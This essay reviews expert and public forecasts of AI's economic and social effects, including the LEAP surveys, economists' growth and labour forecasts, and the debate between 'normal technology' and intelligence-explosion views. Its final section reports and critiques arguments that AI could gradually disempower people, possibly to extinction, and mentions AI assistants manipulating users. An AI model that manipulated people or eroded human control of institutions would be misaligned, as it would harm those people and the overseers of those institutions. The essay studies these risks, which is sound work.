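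Individual answers changed more than the averages did. About 15% of repeat participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Such large revisions in opposite directions, after the same nine months of news, suggest that many people hold their views about 2040 loosely.

Events in those nine months could not directly show what AI will do to society by 2040, so people apparently took recent progress as a guide to the distant future. Repeated surveys like this one can also test whether Amara's law describes a swing in public mood. Lin predicted in 2024 that expectations would slump. Among these experts and superforecasters they rose instead, although a slump could still come.

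The public expects less of AI than experts do, and gave lower median forecasts on most specific questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the public gave a 43% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century. The average level of impact people expected hardly changed over the next nine months.

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
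| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI discovery, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Year AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2037 |

The public's percentages are a little over half the experts' for both 2030 and 2040. If the experts are right, the public is underestimating AI in the short run as well as the long run, which does not fit Amara's law. Or the public could be right and the experts too excited.

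Experts are also more likely than the public to think AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (57.5% compared with 42%). But about two-thirds of each group expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### A predicted share reported as a probability

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of their panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", which the panel's first report presented as a 23% chance of that scenario by 2030. The blogger titotal explained this error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

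The two questions can have very different answers. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 23% despite giving rapid progress no chance at all. Now take someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. This person expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it otherwise. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is

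0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

That is the best answer if the penalty is the square of the error, as it was here. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be 10%, the more likely outcome.

Few people will do this calculation in the middle of a survey. titotal suspects that many gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so. Nobody can now tell how many did, so the 23% has no clear meaning. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Its researchers defended asking about the panel's verdict because they can score it, and noted that their main findings also rest on other questions.

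A commenter on titotal's article raised the separate problem that even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. People who expected less than that still had to call their expectation "slow", so readers cannot tell from the answers how many people expected less.

In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. The median forecast was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a very good professional on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the chance that the assumption holds at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not the 50% that the date alone might suggest.

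### AI's share of electricity

Forecasts of the same quantity at several dates show how people expect change to unfold. In the panel's second survey, which 277 experts answered in August and September 2025, the institute asked what share of American electricity AI would use (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The institute estimated that the share was 1% in 2024, though there is no official figure. The median expert forecast was 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040.

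The share would have to grow by about 48% a year to rise from 1% in 2025 to 7% in 2030, or by 38% a year if we count from 2024. It would then have to grow by only about 5.5% a year to reach 12% by 2040. Growth would also slow in percentage points, from roughly one point a year to half a point a year.

Some slowdown is unavoidable, because if the share kept growing at 48% a year after 2030, AI would need more than all the country's electricity by 2037. The experts' forecast is odd only because growth slows so sharply and so soon. Physical limits could explain this, since power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Demand might also level off, or chips might become so efficient that AI could do much more work with little extra power. Or the experts may have been too timid about 2040, starting from their 2030 figure and adding a little.

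Physical limits seem the least convincing of these explanations. A shortage of power plants should restrain growth most before 2030, when there is little time to build them, but that is when the experts expect growth to be fastest. Efficiency is a more plausible explanation. If chips did twice as much computing per unit of electricity every two and a half years, AI could do 16 times as much computing in 2040 as in 2030 with the same power.

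There is also some evidence of timid thinking. The survey showed experts several outside projections, including one that AI would use about 10% of American electricity by 2030. None of these projections went beyond 2030, so for 2040 the experts had little to start from except their own previous answer.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists forecast AI's share of electricity in 2030 and 2050 under each of three scenarios for AI progress.

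| AI progress by 2030 | Share in 2030 | Share in 2050 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.3% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 8.3% | 1.7 |
| Rapid | 7.4% | 15% | 2.0 |

The economists roughly doubled whatever figure they had given for 2030. If a fixed ceiling on supply were holding the forecasts down, a share already at 7.4% should have less room to grow than one at 2.3%. The doubling looks like a rule of thumb, but it could also be a coincidence, because each figure is a median and different people may be in the middle each time.

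Experts expect some of AI's effects to grow faster in later years. LEAP's combined forecasts put AI-discovered drugs at 6% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2030 and about 23% in 2040, a rise of 1.2 percentage points a year until 2030 and 1.7 after that. Drugs typically take more than ten years to get from the first clinical trials to approval, and the survey's background notes mentioned this delay. People may be readier to forecast late effects when someone tells them how long the delay is.

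A few changes to the survey could separate the explanations:

- To test for physical limits, the institute could ask for a second forecast that assumes plentiful cheap power. If limits are holding the answers down, they should rise a lot.
- To test for saturation and efficiency, it could ask how much computing AI will do in 2040, not only how much electricity it will use.
- To test for timidity, it could ask half the panel about 2040 and the other half about 2050, without asking anyone about 2030. Nearly identical answers would suggest temporal-scope insensitivity. It could also show people the growth rates their answers imply, 48% and then 5.5%, and see whether they want to change them.

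### Economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours, and about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers weighted their answers to compensate for differences in experience and location.

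Participants first made overall forecasts, which took into account their own uncertainty about AI, and then made forecasts that assumed each of three scenarios in turn. The scenarios described what AI could do by 2030, not how widely people would use it. In the slow scenario, AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it could do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid.

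The table gives the economists' median forecasts. The growth figures are averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

| Measure | Recent | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, if rapid | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61% | 58.3% | about 59% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
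| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3% | 10% | 40% | 24% | 62% |

The economists thus expect big advances in AI but almost no change in economic growth. Their 2.5% forecast is a little more optimistic than it looks, because government and private forecasters mostly expect growth to fall to about 2.0% in the next few years and 1.7% in the long run.

The forecast for the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) is further from official projections. The Congressional Budget Office expects about 62% of adults to be in the labour force in the late 2040s, nearly the same as now, while the economists expect 58.3%. The decline would be slow, at about 17 people in every 10,000 adults each year. It would not show up in the unemployment rate, which would stay at about 5%, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

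Some of the decline would be due to the ageing population, so Karger and colleagues estimate AI's part by comparing scenarios. The economists expect 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. Among 270 million American adults, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million.

### One percentage point over 25 years

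The gap between growth of 2.4% a year, the recent rate, and the 3.5% that economists forecast for a world of rapid AI progress would be easy to overlook in any one year. Over 25 years it compounds:

1.024^25 ≈ 1.8

1.035^25 ≈ 2.4

The economy would be about 1.8 times its present size in one case and 2.4 times in the other, a difference of about 30%. Karger and colleagues use the economists' actual forecasts, in which growth changes gradually, and put American output in 2050 at $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion without that assumption. The AI experts in the survey expected growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. After 25 years at that rate, the economy would be 3.6 times as large.

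LEAP's forecast for white-collar jobs is similar. The median expert expects 2% more of them at the end of 2030 than at the start of 2025, compared with 6.8% more if the recent trend continued. Growth would slow from about 1.1% a year to 0.3%. This could happen without anyone losing a job, but there would be about 4% fewer white-collar jobs than if the trend had continued.

The economists' growth forecasts for rapid progress are hard to reconcile with the reasons they gave. Many explained that new technologies take decades to affect productivity, as electricity did in American factories, where the boost came about forty years after the first electric motors. If so, AI should add little to growth before 2030 and much more later. Yet they expect growth to average 3.3% in 2025–2029, before the scenario's AI is complete, and to be only 0.2 points higher twenty years later. Ageing explains some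 of this. Official and private forecasts put growth at 2.0% in 2025–2029 and 1.7% in the late 2040s, so the economists' forecasts are 1.3 points higher at first and 1.8 points higher later. More than two-thirds of the boost would still come in the first few years.

The economists may have picked a figure for 2030 and stayed close to it for 2050, as they seem to have done with electricity. Karger and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people relied too heavily on the historical data shown beside each question. Presentation could also partly explain why similar surveys get different answers. In the summer of 2026, the median LEAP expert expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Karger's economists gave a much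 lower figure, 3.5%, for the United States, though the two groups also differ in expertise.

The medians also make economists look more confident than they are. Assuming rapid progress, their typical 80% range for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 is 45.5% to 61%, and their range for annual growth is 1% to 7%.

The researchers measured how much each source of uncertainty contributed to the total variance in the forecasts. Suppose two economists each think growth could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, but one's best guess is 2.9% and the other's is 3.1%. Nearly all the variance then comes from each person's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Similarly, in the real forecasts of growth to 2030, about 84% of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty and 16% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about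 how fast AI would progress contributed only 0.3%.

This suggests that economists who agree about AI can still disagree about its effects. But two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different things. One might have pictured brilliant software with clumsy robots, and the other software and robots that both work perfectly. The method would count that difference as a disagreement about economics.

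### Accuracy, and the questions nobody has asked

LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. But they had all read the same background notes and historical figures before answering, so their agreement could easily reflect a shared mistake.

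One short-range forecast already looks too low. In the spring of 2026 the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR put one of Anthropic's models at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether people who do well on early questions have different views about the long run. Even if they do, skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting how many people will work in 2050.

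Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions are about institutions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The institute has also asked whether governments will restrict AI releases and how satisfied people will be with their lives. Hardly anyone expects life satisfaction to change much. The researchers left a question about AI teaching in schools out of their results because some forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways.

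Most of the questions are about existing statistics, since researchers could not otherwise score the answers. A forecast of one of these statistics can fit very different societies. Karger and colleagues note that a labour force of 55% of adults would have a historical parallel, because the American figure was below 60% until the 1960s. Many married women did not have paid jobs then. In 2050 the same figure might mean that people retire at 57, that many 25-year-olds have never found a first job, or that one parent in most families stays at home again. Each would affect marriage, pensions and colleges differently, and the researchers did not ask the economists which they had in mind.

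## Arguments over how fast AI will change society

Most economists in these surveys expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 while the economy grows at roughly its usual rate. Some writers have explained in detail how AI could improve quickly but change society slowly, and others argue in similar detail that it will not follow that pattern. Those who expect slow change usually base their arguments on how people adopt new technology, while those who expect fast change base theirs on how much research AI could do.

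### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it affects many people, and each stage has its own limit on speed. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay.

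| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Computing hardware, and researchers crowding into popular ideas |
| Turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Reliability, and knowledge that organisations have never written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn a product's risks |
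| Adaptation of firms, norms and laws | Extreme personalisation | Trial and error across whole industries, and regulation |

Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars have improved in a similar way, by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took over twenty years because developers had to limit crashes, whereas AlphaZero could lose games without harming anyone. Hospitals face the same problem. Epic, a maker of hospital software, produced a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis will not have prescribed them for it.

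Narayanan and Kapoor measure adoption by hours of use instead of number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later the share was 5.7%, above that range but still small. They also expect the value of a task to fall once AI can do it cheaply. If AI wrote standard contracts for almost nothing, lawyers would earn less from contracts and spend their time on whatever AI still did badly.

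Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because benefits and harms come mostly from use. This seems too strong, because AI can also help with the later stages of putting those methods to use, for example by writing the software that connects a new product to a firm's old records. Their argument holds only if some of the delay comes from things AI cannot speed up, such as a regulator's caution or the years it takes a firm to replace its managers.

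These claims are about economics and engineering, and they could be true even if people were excellent at imagining the future. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI researchers consistently overestimate the technology's practical effects because they judge it by tests. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which has correct answers. The profession would change most if AI automated work like drafting court filings, where lawyers can reasonably disagree about how to do it.

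They make another claim about imagination when they decline to look beyond the world of advanced AI that they describe. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial society, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This is reasonable, but it means that they forecast slow change without saying what comes afterwards.

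### What would count against the slow case

Narayanan and Kapoor offer two predictions as tests of their view of human abilities. They think AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so a chatbot that raised a lot of money for charity would not refute the second prediction.

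Neither prediction is a good test of speed, because AI could become very good at forecasting elections while hospitals took just as long to adopt it. A better test would be whether AI is used for decisions with serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. If courts, insurers and hospitals widely let AI models only two or three years old make such decisions, and the results were good enough for them to continue, the central claim would be wrong.

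Ordinary-looking progress over the next few years would not settle much, because both sides of the argument expect it. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) compares the view that AI is a normal technology with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Both sides expect AI to remain mostly a tool until someone develops a strong form of artificial general intelligence. Until then, they expect it to pass most existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029.

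In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise people who point to a bottleneck without asking whether it could be reduced. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to know whether trials could be faster.

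A new drug might need four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials. If AI did the laboratory work overnight, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve. If regulators also found a safe way to halve the trials, it would arrive after four. The forecast that AI will change society slowly therefore depends partly on how much people reform the institutions that cause the delay, and Kapoor and colleagues, who make that forecast, are themselves campaigning for reform.

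They have also become more interested in whether AI could automate AI research. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a sudden break. The 2026 group agrees that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, but sees a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a run of accepted papers would be evidence against their view.

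### AI as social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object to the usual picture of AI's effects. In *AI as Social Technology*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations among people by simplifying information. For example, a price reduces a farmer's weather, costs and debts to one number that a distant buyer can use, and a benefits form reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes that a clerk can check. A large language model summarises a vast amount of writing, and so connects its users indirectly with the people who wrote it.

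All these summaries leave things out. A model trained to do well on average may do worse in rare cases. If it assessed benefit claims, it might treat most families correctly but fail a claimant whose situation hardly appears in its training data. The paper form may fail the same claimant for a different reason. Farrell and Shalizi think researchers should study what happens when AI's simplifications reinforce, reshape or replace the older ones.

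They joke that the Singularity, the moment when technology is supposed to transform human life beyond recognition, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. They see AI as a further stage of it, and they call stories about all-powerful machines "not nearly weird enough" because real societies are much messier. Their claim is mainly about imagination, and it fits the earlier example in which ten possible developments produce 1,024 different futures.

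Farrell and Shalizi also think AI's consequences are impossible to predict, and they give no timetable, so neither slow nor rapid change over a decade would prove them wrong. Evidence that AI models had become agents with lasting aims of their own would count against their view, since they consider it a category error to see large models as agents in the making.

### A century of research in ten years

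The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect that period to begin soon after AI as a whole can do as much research as all human researchers, which they think will happen within twenty years and perhaps much sooner.

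They note that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. The number of human researchers, adjusted for skill, grows by at most 4% a year.

If AI's contribution to science grew 25-fold every year, it would be 0.16% as large as that of human researchers two years before parity, 4% as large one year before, and about 25 times as large one year after. People who judged AI by its recent contribution would therefore have little warning, and exponential growth bias would make this worse. The argument is also hard to test in advance, because AI that contributes almost nothing to science this year could be two years or fifty years from parity.

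More research effort does not produce proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from economics:

growth of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Dividing by A^2.4 represents progress getting harder as technology advances, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first.

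Under the formula, technology currently grows by about 1.25% a year. For it to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, effort must then keep growing by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after parity, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

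This leaves a large margin for error. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments, which AI cannot multiply so quickly. If thinking makes up 70% of the input to research and everything else stays fixed, the required increase rises from 600-fold to about 9,000-fold, because 9,000^0.7 is close to 600. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in their cautious scenario.

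The calculation assumes, however, that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, which isn't true of the drug in the earlier example. For the drug to arrive ten times as fast, its trials would have to take little more than a year instead of eight, however clever the chemists were. MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried a formula in which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. With that formula, ten million times as much effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder to make. They accept that their case is then no longer clear.

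They reply that progress is an average across many fields, so slow progress in medicine would not prevent a century of progress overall if mathematics and computer science moved fast enough. This may be correct about the total amount of research, but it is less convincing about society. Their own list of twentieth-century advances includes penicillin, oral contraceptives and tractors. Most families would notice a century of progress in medicine and farming much more than a century in pure mathematics.

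Almost all of this argument is about engineering and the economics of research. It would be seriously undermined if AI clearly matched human researchers but new medicines, materials and machines were still arriving at the old rate several years later. It would also be weakened if the growth of AI's research effort slowed to less than a doubling each year. So far, one of its inputs, the length of tasks AI can complete, has grown faster than they assumed. They cited a doubling time of seven months and thought AI might manage month-long tasks in three to six years. At METR's latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the longest task length would grow from 27 hours to 167, about a month of full-time work, in another nine or ten months.

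### Two and a half terms of office

If a century of developments took a decade, a government with a four-year term would face forty years of them before the next election. At that pace, a president elected in 1924 would have faced the atomic bomb, the first satellites and the contraceptive pill in a single term. A child would live through 130 years' worth of change during 13 years of school.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. Problems arise from whatever does not speed up. They compare a tenfold speedup to living through 1925–2025 at the normal speed but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some delays are set by law. American drug regulators, for example, must announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days in advance, and at ten times the speed those 15 days would bring 150 days of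 developments. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Comparisons such as the 31-hour crisis help people picture fast change, but they are not evidence that it will happen or that AI will reach parity.

Both sides agree that institutions are slow to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's effects will be delayed until institutions adapt, while MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the effects will come first and institutions will cope badly. Each could be right about different technologies. A new way of teaching children needs the cooperation of thousands of schools, so it would probably spread at the speed Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A new weapon could be adopted much faster because it needs the cooperation of only one government. Military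 affairs could therefore change extremely fast within a decade while courts and schools changed at their usual pace.

AI may also differ from earlier technologies even if it spreads no faster than they did. If it took forty years to replace most paid work, it would have spread about as slowly as electric motors did in factories, but the result would be unprecedented. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens writes that AI may be very unlike a normal technology, and she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

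### Why growth forecasts differ so much

The disagreement looks very large when expressed as economic growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (October 2025), compares published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Most economists expected between 0.1% and 1.5%, while most people inside the AI industry expected between 3% and 30%. The table shows how much larger the economy would become under these forecasts than if it grew by 2% a year without AI.

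| Extra growth a year | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% larger | 2% larger |
| 1.5% | 16% larger | 44% larger |
| 3% | 34% larger | 2.1 times as large |
| 30% | 13 times as large | 630 times as large |

The range of forecasts among insiders is far wider than the gap between the most cautious insiders and the most optimistic of these economists. An extra 3% of growth a year would be a historic boom in an economy people would still recognise, while an extra 30% a year would be unprecedented.

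Cunningham thinks the dispute is mainly about what AI will be able to do, and some of the economists' methods support this. According to Karger and colleagues, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel based their forecast on estimates of the tasks that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could perform with additional software. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is only about 0.07 percentage points a year, considered what seemed realistic in the near term. An insider who expects AI to do nearly all work is forecasting the effects of a much more capable technology.

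Karger and colleagues explicitly disagree with Cunningham's diagnosis, because disagreement about the pace of AI explained so little of the spread in their survey. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between the groups. Cunningham's diagnosis and the survey results could both be correct, since Cunningham compared published forecasts, which often rest on different assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same scenarios. Holding AI's abilities fixed may remove much of the gap between 0.1% and 30% but still leave plenty of disagreement. If Cunningham is right, economists should raise their growth forecasts substantially as they see AI improve. If they come to expect much better AI but don't change their growth forecasts, the dispute is about economics.

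Growth of 30% would probably require AI and robots that can replace almost all human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate why with a robot that costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as a person earning $50,000 a year. It does $250,000 worth of work a year and costs about $25,000 to run, so it pays for itself in under six months. If its owner spends the income on more robots, their number doubles about twice a year. But only the first robots will earn this much, because the price of their work will fall as millions of them compete for it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect for any automated task.

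In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and found such growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. But they did not think anyone should be highly confident of it, partly because little is known about how strictly governments would regulate AI.

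Some disagreements about dates come from asking about different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use. These dates are very loose estimates, so the 69-year gap is only weak evidence of how long AI researchers expect adoption to take. A similar survey the year before had put full automation in 2164, and changes of wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

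Sarma and colleagues add that differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Different readings of the history of technology

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps in this debate, which they call transformationalists and sceptics, disagree less about AI itself than about history. The camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological progress tends to accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

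The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about the future pace of progress. Both accept that an individual technology follows an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil thinks progress as a whole keeps accelerating because a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, while Modis thinks it must eventually level off too. Data from the steep part of the curve fit both views.

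Sceptics can be wrong about the long run too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Use in the United States has since reached about 92%. Kurzweil's critics think he overestimates long-run change by assuming that no natural limit is near, but Modis underestimated it by assuming the opposite.

People can even draw opposite conclusions from the same study. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that ideas are getting harder to find, with research productivity halving about every 13 years. Fisher and Severini treat this as a problem for transformationalists, which assumes that research effort will keep growing at roughly its old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the exponent of 2.4 in their formula from the same study, but conclude that AI would make research effort grow fast enough to overcome the difficulty.

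Fisher and Severini say that none of their three questions has a scientifically provable answer. This seems right for very long periods, but too pessimistic for the next ten or twenty years. Researchers can measure how much of a scientist's work AI does, how long drug trials take, and whether firms that adopt AI reorganise faster than firms that adopted electric motors did. These measurements could show which side's assumptions hold for existing technology, though they would not show where history is heading.

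The future may also depend on which side people believe. Fisher and Severini note that if enough governments and companies think AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to try to build it first, which makes AGI more likely to arrive. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade only if people keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down.

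## Arguments that gradual change could weaken people's hold on institutions

If a century of progress took a decade, institutions might fail because they could not keep up. Some researchers think people could also lose control of institutions that do keep up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces what they contribute, even if nobody plans this and no AI rebels.

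### How people could lose influence step by step

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence simply because firms and governments need them. A firm that treats its staff badly loses them, and a government depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers who mostly cooperate. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

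| System | What it needs from people | How AI could reduce the need |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and spending out of wages | AI does the work, and more of what firms produce goes to running AI |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | AI writes, recommends and keeps people company |
| State | Taxes, staff, soldiers and consent | Taxes on AI profits, automated offices, surveillance and weapons |

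Suppose AI does clerical work well enough that the employer with 1,000 clerical posts stops replacing clerks who leave. The firm saves money, and its customers get faster service. The government collects less tax on wages, so it taxes the firm's profits and pays the townspeople an income. Each of these decisions is sensible for whoever makes it, and the townspeople may be no poorer than before. But they now depend on the government for income instead of funding it through their taxes, and if it later cuts that income, they cannot threaten to stop work. The firm has become one of the government's main sources of money, so ministers will listen when it asks for lower taxes.

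Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence over one system to spread to the others. If people look to the state to protect them from the economy, they depend even more on the state just as it comes to need them less. Competition adds to the pressure to remove human oversight. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a country whose army requires such approval may likewise fall behind its rivals.

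Rising incomes could hide people's loss of influence. Suppose people receive half of all income, and their income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 6%. After 25 years they are 64% richer but receive only 19% of all income. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do everything, so high wages would be a poor guide to what comes next.

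Proponents think the process could end in human extinction if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy and governments no longer have a reason to intervene. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a population can lose most of its influence and still keep its pensions, property and food supply. Extinction would require several further failures.

The claim that governments serve the people they need also has exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues support it by pointing to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments seldom dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still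 needs workers and soldiers, and that most pensioners live among people whose work the state needs. No country today has a government that needs hardly any of its people, so there is no example of how such a government would treat them.

### Accumulating harms and lost expertise

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects the danger to come from many smaller harms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kasirzadeh's 2025 account, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. None of these would destroy a society alone, but together they could weaken it until a crisis causes a collapse it cannot reverse. Pierson's slow causes similarly have no visible effect until they cross a threshold.

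Small losses across several safeguards could make it much more likely that they all fail at once. Suppose a country has five safeguards that can each stop a crisis from spreading, such as backup power and trusted news, and each fails independently 20% of the time. All five fail in about 0.03% of crises. If slow damage raises each failure rate to 50%, all five fail in about 3% of crises, roughly a hundred times as often.

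People living through Kasirzadeh's scenario would see many of the separate harms but might underestimate their combined effect. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, many of the steps would look like improvements.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI damages institutions from within by weakening expertise, removing occasions for people to question decisions, and isolating colleagues from one another. In one of their invented examples, a tax office tells somebody that they owe $100,000 because its AI system has found unpaid tax. Nobody in the office knows how the system arrived at the figure, so the taxpayer has no reasoning to dispute. People could lose the ability to challenge decisions in this way even if they all kept their jobs and votes.

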